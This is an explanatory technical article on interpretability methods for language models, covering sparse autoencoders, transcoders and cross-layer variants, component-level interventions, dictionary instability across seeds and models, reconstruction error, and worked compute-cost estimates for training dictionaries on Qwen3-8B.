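# Interpretability Methods That Need Trained Feature Dictionaries: Cost, Model Coverage and Comparison with Component-Level Interventions

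## Learned features, model components and interventions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain this computation in terms a person can follow. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes only one internal quantity while the model runs and compares the output with what the model would otherwise have produced.

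Interventions can change a model's components or its learned features. Components are the parts that the architecture supplies, such as neurons and attention heads. Learned features exist only after someone has trained a second network, called a dictionary, on the model's internal activity. Dictionaries include sparse autoencoders, transcoders and their multi-layer variants. A fitted direction is a vector for one concept, and it takes less work to produce than a dictionary because it can be computed from a few labelled examples. Dictionaries and fitted directions are both artifacts, meaning that someone has to make them before an intervention can use them.

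### The residual stream, attention heads and neurons

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each with an attention sublayer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Neither sublayer replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as

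$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

where the sum runs over the layer's attention heads, which also have access to the vectors of earlier tokens. The running vector is the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out, it is simply the sum of the token's original embedding and every earlier sublayer's output, and it does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

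An attention head reads information from one token's residual stream and writes to another's. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are summed, so a researcher can remove one head's contribution without changing the others.

The MLP works on one token at a time. In its plain form it expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry, and projects the result back down:

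$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

Each entry of $h$, the hidden vector before the down-projection, is a neuron. The same definition applies to the many recent models that compute $h$ by multiplying two projections together. Neuron $k$ has a value $h_k$ on each token and writes in a fixed direction, column $k$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

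Unlike neurons, individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the whole stream, and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The axes of the MLP's hidden layer are special because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

### Why single neurons mix meanings

The main reason to train a feature dictionary is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that activate on unrelated clusters, such as poetry and dice.

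The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition deliberately by training very small networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When five features had to fit into two dimensions and most were active at once, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, the network represented more of them, in overlapping directions. An active feature then looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. But features that are rarely active together rarely interfere with each other, and the nonlinearity can filter out much of the faint noise.

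Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable because there are more features than neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two neurons represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though the features are at right angles and not in superposition. A rotation would align each feature with a single neuron.

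Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise from the toy result to real networks. The survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) does cite some direct evidence. Researchers used sparse linear probes (simple classifiers that may use only a few neurons) and found signs of superposition in the early layers of a language model. Opinion on neurons has also shifted since, as shown by the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". Still, people began to train dictionaries because of superposition. If it holds, the natural units of a model are directions that outnumber its neurons, and nobody knows those directions in advance.

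### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its own input from a small number of active units. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which documents a large public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, it is

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

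Here $x$ is an activation vector with $n$ entries, taken from one site in the model, meaning the attention output, MLP output or residual stream at a given layer. The encoder, on the left, turns $x$ into $M$ feature values, with $M$ much larger than $n$ and most of the values zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each feature's direction by its value and sums the results. A learned feature, which many papers call a latent, consists of a value $f_i$ that changes from token to token and a fixed direction $d_i$, which is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$.

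Training minimises a loss with two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. Early SAEs used the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero, and defined $S$ as the sum of the feature values. Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU, which zeroes every value below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged, and defined $S$ as the number of non-zero features. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and zeroes the rest.

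Sparse dictionary learning goes back at least to Olshausen and Field in 1997. Its current use on language models dates to 2023, when Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published independent versions, the latter in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted the feature's activity on new text. On average, their features scored higher than the model's own coordinates and several standard decompositions, but the margin shrank in deeper layers and had nearly disappeared by the last. Individual scores varied considerably, from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five features of one dictionary, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

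Two numbers describe the quality of a dictionary. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means one no better than the mean. A low FVU is limited evidence of a good reconstruction, because FVU treats errors of the same size alike, whether or not they affect the model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues therefore also replaced the true activation with the reconstruction in the running model and measured how much worse its predictions became. FVU was roughly similar across the three sites, but predictions worsened more when the replacement was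 in the residual stream, probably because the stream carries everything the later layers receive, while one sublayer's output is only a small fraction of it.

### Transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE and a different target. It takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

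$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The last term is again the sum of the feature values. Dunefsky and colleagues developed the method but credit the idea to Templeton and colleagues and to Li and colleagues, who had proposed it without exploring it.

An SAE describes a vector, while a transcoder is an approximate stand-in for a computation, and that makes a practical difference to anyone tracing causes through the model. Between an SAE feature before an MLP and another one after it lie thousands of neurons with their nonlinearities, so the strength of the link changes with every input. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in one layer to feature $j$ in a later layer, on the same token, is

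$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that the first feature writes and $e_j$ is row $j$ of the later encoder, the direction that the second feature reads. Only $z_i$ depends on the input. The dot product is a constant that one can compute from the weights without running any text. By a similar calculation on the token embeddings, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small whose strongest tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so presumably a detector of Polish and neighbouring surnames. The features seem about as readable as those of SAEs. In a blind rating of 50 features of each kind from one model, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's, too small a gap to rank the two.

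In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained skip transcoders, a variant of the transcoder that adds a linear term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the output. This term can capture the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, leaving the sparse features to represent the rest.

Crosscoders extend the SAE to several layers at once. A crosscoder computes a single set of feature values from the activations of all the layers and uses it to reconstruct those activations, with a separate decoder direction for each feature at each layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a note they labelled preliminary. They wanted to avoid duplication, because a concept that stays in the residual stream for ten layers turns up as ten features in ten separate SAEs. A crosscoder can also span two different models,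 which gives a way to compare them.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the transcoder across layers, as the crosscoder does for the SAE. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The crosscoder note reported initial experiments with CLTs, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed them in full. When its largest CLT replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of a varied set of prompts. However, a CLT can reproduce a model's outputs through a different mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known circuit of several steps, for which a CLT can learn a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same answers.

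### Ablating, patching, clamping and adding a direction

Ablating a unit means removing its contribution by setting its value to zero or to its average. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that was active on apostrophes, this mainly made a following "s" less likely, as expected if the feature helps the model write "let's". Researchers also ablate everything outside a chosen set of units and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called faithfulness.

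Patching replaces a unit's value with the value it had on another input. Cunningham and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice hands a snack to someone, and a second version with Vanessa in Bob's place. They recorded the feature values $\bar{c}_j$ on the second sentence and moved a chosen set $F$ of features to those values while the model processed the first:

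$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, d_j$$

It took fewer patched features to bring the output close to the Vanessa version than it took principal components, the standard statistical alternative.

Clamping holds a unit at a value the researcher chooses. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) clamped features in the open Qwen-3 models, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is the right next word only if "accountant" follows. On prompts that a model got right, they set the features for the planned word to zero, and the model predicted "an" less often. On prompts that it got wrong, they set those features to five times their usual value, and performance on the "an" cases rose sharply. Boosting random features did not help. These experiments require pre-trained transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen used the circuit-tracer software,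 whose documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, starts from a model that already has them.

Adding a direction, often called steering, means replacing the activation $x$ with $x + \alpha v$ for some vector $v$ and strength $\alpha$, regardless of what the activation already contains. The vector can be a feature's decoder direction. It can also be a fitted direction, which needs no dictionary, such as the average activation on texts that show a concept minus the average on texts that do not.

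Researchers can perform the first three operations on components using only the model. They can set a neuron to zero, replace a head's output with its output on another prompt, or hold either at a fixed value.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an MLP has two neurons, and an SAE trained on their activations has three features with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. On some token, the activation is $x = (2.6, 1.7)$.

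The encoder comes first. Let it take the dot product of $x$ with each direction, add biases of −0.6, −2 and −1.92, and set anything negative to zero. The dot products are 2.6, 1.7 and 2.92, so the feature values are (2, 0, 1). Two features are active, and this token counts as 2 towards L0. With no decoder bias, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = 2\,d_1 + 0\,d_2 + 1\,d_3 = (2.6,\ 0.8)$$

and the error is $x - \hat{x} = (0, 0.9)$. Its squared length is 0.81, against 9.65 for $x$ itself. If the mean activation were zero and every token looked like this one, the FVU would be about 0.08.

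Now clamp feature 3 to zero. The decoder gives $2\,d_1 = (2, 0)$. Using that as it stands would also throw away the part of the activation that the SAE never captured, so one adds the error back and gets (2, 0.9). This is exactly $x - d_3$. The reconstruction has dropped out of the result, and the same happens for any target value $v$:

$$x' = x + (v - f_3)\, d_3$$

Clamping one feature therefore adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation. The multiple is the target value minus the feature's current value, $f_3$, which the encoder computes. With $f_3 = 1$ and a target of 4, for example, the step is $3\,d_3$ and the activation becomes (4.4, 4.1). The arithmetic is the same for a transcoder feature, but the step is added to the MLP's output.

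Subtracting the vector $d_3$ without using the encoder would also give (2, 0.9), but the subtraction would apply to every token. On a token with activation (2, 0), the encoder gives feature 3 a value of zero, so the clamp changes nothing, whereas subtracting $d_3$ moves the activation to (1.4, −0.8).

Ablating the first neuron means setting the first coordinate to zero, which needs no SAE and turns $x$ into (0, 1.7). Of the 2.6 removed, 2 came from feature 1 and 0.6 from feature 3. The 0.8 that feature 3 contributed to the second neuron remains. The encoder outputs zero for all three features on (0, 1.7), so, as measured by the dictionary, ablating one neuron has turned off two features. Clamping feature 3 also affects feature 1. Because $d_1$ and $d_3$ overlap, the encoder's value for feature 1 falls from 2 to 1.4 on the clamped activation.

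## Why a feature dictionary is tied to the model it was trained on

A trained dictionary fits the activations that one model produced at one site on one body of text. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which documents a public collection of SAEs for the Qwen models, describes each SAE as a feature basis "for a specific layer of a specific model". How badly a dictionary fails on other activations depends on what has changed.

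### Width and coordinates

A feature dictionary cannot run on a model whose activations have a different width from those it was trained on. Its encoder has one column for each dimension of the activation it takes as input. The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions in Qwen3-8B and 5,120 in Qwen3.5-27B, so an encoder trained on Qwen3-8B's residual stream cannot multiply Qwen3.5-27B's activations.

Equal widths are not enough either. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B both have 4,096 dimensions, and a dictionary for one will run on the other and return feature values. But those values need not mean anything, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Suppose model B is model A with its residual stream rotated by a matrix $R$, a change that leaves the output the same. A's encoder still computes different values on B:

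$$x_B = R\,x_A, \qquad W_{\text{enc}}\,x_B = W_{\text{enc}} R\,x_A \neq W_{\text{enc}}\,x_A$$

A dictionary that fits B has encoder $W_{\text{enc}}R^{\top}$ and decoder $R\,W_{\text{dec}}$, with the decoder bias rotated too. Because $R^{\top}R$ is the identity, each feature has the same value on every token in B as it has in A with the original dictionary. But all the directions have changed, and working out the new ones requires knowing $R$.

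Suppose the three-feature dictionary in the worked example was trained on model A's two-dimensional residual stream, and model B's stream is the same but rotated by 90 degrees. The activation (2.6, 1.7) becomes (−1.7, 2.6), and the encoder's output changes from (2, 0, 1) to (0, 0.6, 0). The two active features are now inactive, and the inactive one is active. The squared reconstruction error rises from 0.81 to 6.89, compared with the activation's squared length of 9.65.

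Two training runs start from different random weights, and nothing in ordinary training pushes them towards the same axes, although real models are not exact rotations of each other. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained a pair of translating maps for every sublayer to carry an edit from one model to another. This is only indirect evidence that separately trained models use different coordinates, since their two models also differed in how they were built. Models may still have a good deal in common despite different coordinates, and some attempts to move a dictionary with a fitted map have succeeded.

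Neurons have a weaker version of the same problem. The nonlinearity prevents a free rotation, but the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so neuron 1,938 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 1,938 in another.

### Layer, site, checkpoint and training text

All the layers of a model share one residual stream, so a direction can keep its meaning across some layers. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fitted affine maps (a matrix plus a constant vector) to predict one layer's activations from an earlier layer's. The maps explained a large part of the variance in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, and in Gemma they explained less as the layers lay further apart. So a dictionary should lose accuracy gradually as it is moved layer by layer. The raw size of activations can also vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, according to McDougall and colleagues,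 so a threshold suited to one scale could leave a feature permanently on or off at another.

A feature dictionary can transfer worse to a different site in the same layer than to the same site in a different layer. The attention SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 take as input the joined outputs of all the heads, before the matrix that projects them into the residual stream, so their input has different coordinates from the stream and may differ in width.

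A chat model usually starts from the weights of a base model, and most features in a dictionary trained on the base model seem to remain usable after the further training. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned their base-model dictionaries on conversations, with user prompts from public datasets and replies from the Gemma models themselves. They cite earlier results that this fine-tuning usually preserves most features. The Qwen Team trained dictionaries on the base version of six models and the instruction-tuned version of only one, so anyone studying the chat versions of the other six has to rely on their similarity to the base models or train new dictionaries.

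A dictionary's features depend partly on its training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing activations from the same stream of text, at one site in one model. Random sampling gave better reconstructions, but deliberately picking activations far apart from each other gave features that a language model could describe more accurately in 79% of the matched comparisons.

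Even rules of thumb about features may not carry over from one model to another. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested which statistics could predict, before any steering, whether a feature's effects would be consistent and contained, using 300 features in each of four models. The best predictor in GPT-2 small was how closely neighbouring features crowded the feature's decoder direction. In Pythia-70M it was the feature's direct effect on the output, at least for side effects on other features, and in Gemma-2-2B it was the geometry of the encoder. The type of dictionary also varied between the models, so the comparison cannot separate the model's influence from the dictionary's.

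### What each intervention needs

Interventions differ in what someone has to make before the first experiment.

| What someone must make | Interventions that depend on it | When the work starts again |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ablating, patching or clamping a neuron, an attention head or a layer's output | Never |
| One small fit per concept | Adding a difference in means, editing along a probe's direction, swapping values within a trained subspace | For each new concept and each new model |
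| One large fit per model | Ablating, clamping or steering with dictionary features | For each new model, and usually for each layer and site |
| A model trained to be sparse | Ablating or clamping neurons and channels that have few connections | For each new model |

A trained subspace is a small set of directions, found by gradient descent, within which swapping activations between two inputs changes a chosen behaviour. Like dictionaries, trained subspaces, probes and differences in means depend on the model's coordinates, so rotating those coordinates would ruin all of them. A dictionary takes far more work to replace than a fitted direction, but it supplies directions for many concepts at once, including ones that nobody thought to label.

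In the last row, the artifact is the model itself. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels (single coordinates of the residual stream), which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them. The sparsity also removes the freedom to rotate, because a rotation would make the zero weights non-zero.

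To measure the benefit, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens each, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units that kept the loss below a target when all other units were held at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

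Understanding a circuit in this detail let Gao and colleagues predict when it would fail. One model chose between one closing bracket and two by estimating the nesting depth, which it did by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole context. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did make mistakes on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes, which is some evidence that the mechanism is not peculiar to sparse models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones could be explained individually, which was not the case in dense models.

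Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of the same ability, and they do not expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. Not every unit in these models' circuits has a single meaning, especially on harder tasks.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one by training the two-way maps mentioned above, which they call bridges. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's coordinates, the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second test, on colons and line breaks, had a smaller effect. They point out that each bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder whose hidden layer is the sparse model's residual stream. A bridged model is therefore fitted to one dense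 model, like a dictionary, and belongs in the third row of the table.

### Three borderline cases

A researcher can ablate a neuron without a written description of it. Descriptions help in choosing a neuron and understanding the result, but someone has to run a language model over many examples to produce them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which traced circuits through neurons without a dictionary, treats automated descriptions as a complement to the method. Labels for dictionary features are also optional for interventions, although the features themselves still require training.

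A neuron basis with a trained correction is less clear-cut. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes an attempt to replace each MLP in Gemma 3 4B with its own most active neurons, around 50 per token. Used directly, the result was poor, with an FVU above 1. The researchers then trained one matrix to correct the pruned output $y$:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y$$

With the correction, the model's next-token probabilities stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders in place of the MLPs. The FVU remained substantially higher than the transcoders', so much of what a transcoder reconstructs seems to have little influence on the output. Researchers need the matrix to run the pruned model, but not to ablate or clamp a neuron in the original model. They have to train it again for each new model, but it has only $n^2$ weights for a stream of $n$ dimensions, compared with about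 $32n^2$ for an SAE with 16 times as many features as dimensions, the usual ratio in *Qwen-Scope*.

Natural-language autoencoders describe activations in ordinary English instead of using a list of features, but they belong with dictionaries because they also need extensive training on one model and one site. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the design, in which developers adapt two copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. To intervene, one would edit the text and pass it through the reconstructor. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), both copies start from Qwen3-8B and learn from its residual stream at layer 24, first with supervised training and then with reinforcement learning. The texts can contain information that is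 hard to get by asking the model directly. In a test on English essays by writers with nine native languages, Qwen3-8B identified the writer's native language more accurately from the verbalizer's texts than from the essays, under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question.

Every intervention in the table reads or writes activations. If a company offers its model only through an API that takes and returns text, the company can use all of these interventions, but outsiders can use none of them, however little the artifact costs.

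### Different seeds, different features

Dictionary training starts from random weights, which are set by a seed. If the features were already in the model, training with a different seed should find the same ones. In an encouraging early result, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, based on two seeds at several layers.

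Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested larger dictionaries and found much less agreement. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. An SAE's features have no natural order, so they used a matching algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). The SAEs trained on Pythia-160M had about 33,000 features and shared 42% of them, while those trained on Llama 3 8B had 131,000 and shared 30%.

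Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one SAE. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew wider and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the feature values than for TopK SAEs. These differences help explain why previous studies that used smaller ReLU dictionaries found over 90% agreement in GPT-2.

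Transcoders have the same problem, and making them wider does not fix it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that, for TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, going from 32,000 features to a million raised the number shared between two seeds only from 9,800 to 22,000, so the shared fraction fell from about 30% to about 2%. Most of the shared features in most of these dictionaries matched single neurons. Many of the others had hardly moved during training, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 between their random starting directions and final ones. This depends on the training method, though, because most of the active features in a JumpReLU transcoder did move away from their starting directions.

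Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One SAE in Paulo and Belrose's comparison had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A description of this feature predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1, yet the closest feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more consistency between runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42% above, because their dictionaries were half the size and they compared only decoder directions.

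Most features in that experiment reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from both groups and measured the damage, removing four times as many of the unstable ones, which rarely reappeared, because they were active less often. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Descriptions of the unstable features also mentioned word fragments far more often. But the unstable features from different runs lay in much the same subspace, so each run may have learned different axes for it.

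SAEs can disagree in this way even when their reconstructions are accurate. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. At 25 and 50 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. Under strict matching, however, only 2% of the features agreed with the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. They also proved that training on a fixed fraction of the data leads to the same features in the limit, but the proof assumes that the best solution is unique, which is itself in question.

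This limits what an intervention on a feature can prove. If clamping a feature changes the output, the model is sensitive to that direction, whatever the dictionary's seed. But this doesn't show that the feature is one of the model's own units, because a second dictionary might divide the same behaviour differently. Training every dictionary with the same seed can hide this problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope had the same seed, and they suspect that this contributed to another group's success in matching features between its layers. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest pooling the features of several runs and building a new SAE from those that recur. After brief tuning, these SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones, but the method requires training several dictionaries to produce one. Neurons and attention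 heads don't need this check because they are the same each time the model is loaded.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary also misses part of every activation. When Poduval and colleagues replaced activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B with SAE reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398 in the best case, which used 320 active features per token and gave each SAE an unmodified activation as input.

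Some of the shortfall comes from the dictionary's size. McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs miss features that wider ones capture. But width may not explain all of it. Duan cites a 2024 finding by Engels and colleagues that substantial parts of the error can be predicted from the original activation. Random noise would not be predictable in this way, so the error probably contains structure that the dictionary doesn't capture.

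In an ordinary model nobody knows the true features, so there is nothing to compare a dictionary with. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) therefore uses a model designed so that its MLP output is a sparse sum of known vectors. A transcoder trained on this model had 3.8 times less error than an SAE, and the average cosine similarity between its directions and the true ones was 52.6% higher. An SAE trained only on a layer's output can therefore learn directions that differ from those the layer uses, even when a correct answer exists.

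For a single edit, adding the error back avoids the splicing loss, as in the worked example. But the edit still cannot change the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If that part carries some of the concept, setting the feature to zero will not remove the concept completely. Methods that replace the model's own activations with reconstructions cannot avoid the splicing loss this way.

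Substituting SAE reconstructions at several layers does more damage than at one, because each SAE after the first receives input that the earlier replacements have distorted. Each was trained on clean activations, and its training data may have contained nothing similar. When Poduval and colleagues replaced between four and seven layers of Gemma-2-9B in sequence with ordinary SAEs, the loss rose by 1.591 to 2.371. Assuming the usual natural-logarithm units, the typical probability of the correct next token fell to between about a fifth and a tenth of its normal value.

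Their alternative, the residualized SAE or ReSAE, trains each later dictionary only on what an affine map cannot predict from the previous selected layer:

$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m)$$

Here $h_m$ is the activation at the $m$-th selected layer, and $A_m$ and $c_m$ are the fitted matrix and constant. During an intervention, the prediction starts from the previous layer's reconstruction, so the next SAE's input excludes any earlier error that passes through the affine map. The rise in loss on Gemma fell by roughly half, to between 0.743 and 1.093. When each ReSAE received clean activations, the rise was only 0.026 to 0.058, so most of the remaining increase came from errors passed from layer to layer.

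On Pythia, replacing all four layers with ordinary SAEs did less harm than the total from replacing each layer alone, especially when few features were active. ReSAEs came closer to that total, which makes their combined effect easier to predict from tests on single layers. However, ordinary SAEs did less damage than ReSAEs on Pythia when very few features were active. ReSAEs also reconstructed less of the variance at every setting on Pythia, including those where they preserved the model's predictions better.

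## What it costs to train, store and label the dictionaries

Training one small dictionary takes little compute. The cost rises because researchers usually want dictionaries for every layer of a model, and often for several sites, widths and sparsity levels. A full set can have more parameters than the model itself. Training it also requires many recorded activations, and the features have no names until someone labels them, which adds to the cost.

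### A cost model

An SAE with $M$ features, trained on activations with $n$ dimensions, has $nM$ weights in its encoder and the same number in its decoder:

$$P = 2nM$$

The biases are too few to matter. A plain transcoder has the same number of weights, because an MLP's input and output are both as wide as the residual stream.

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Running a network forwards takes about two operations per weight for each token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training one dictionary on $T$ tokens therefore takes about $6PT$ operations. The language model also has to run on those tokens to produce the activations. It only runs forwards, which takes about $2NT$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters, and one run supplies activations for every layer. The total for $K$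 dictionaries of equal size is

$$C \approx 2NT + 6KPT$$

*Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) also divides the cost into a fixed part for the activations and a part that grows with the number of dictionaries.

$K$ can become large because it is a product. For every layer of a Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues trained 12 SAEs (three sites, two widths and two sparsity settings) and 8 transcoders (two widths and two sparsity settings, each with and without the linear skip term). The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, which makes 1,240 dictionaries, or 2,480 with a second set for the chat version. They trained more dictionaries at four selected layers.

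Storage is simpler to work out. Saving the activations from one site takes $nT$ numbers, at two or four bytes each.

### A worked estimate for Qwen3-8B

The figures below are estimates from the cost model, not costs the Qwen Team reported. The width, number of features and number of layers come from *Qwen-Scope*, and the figure of 0.5 billion training tokens comes from Alibaba Cloud. The estimates assume that each SAE processed every token once, without shortcuts for sparse features.

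| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for one layer | 2 × 4,096 × 65,536 | 537 million |
| Weights for all layers | 36 × 537 million | 19.3 billion |
| Operations to train the SAEs | 6 × 19.3 billion × 0.5 billion | $5.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Operations to run Qwen3-8B | 2 × 8.2 billion × 0.5 billion | $0.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Total operations | sum of the two rows above | $6.6 \times 10^{19}$ |
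| Activations, if stored at 32 bits | 36 × 4,096 × 4 bytes × 0.5 billion | 295 terabytes |

This estimate covers one sparsity setting, whose dictionaries have 19.3 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model. The Qwen Team released two settings. The second can use the same activations, so the two together take about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The team also used an extra loss term to revive features that had stopped activating. A similar term added about 10% to the compute in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Failed runs and searches for good training settings would add an unknown amount.

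Figures from Ameisen and colleagues imply that an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed performs about $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. At that rate, one sparsity setting for Qwen3-8B takes about 37 hours on a single chip. Assuming an H100 rents for 2.50 dollars an hour, the compute costs about 90 dollars.

Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens takes about 750 times as many operations as the set of SAEs. Fitting a direction by taking a difference in means over 200 texts of 100 tokens requires only a forward run on 20,000 tokens. That takes about $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations, roughly 200,000 times fewer than the set of SAEs.

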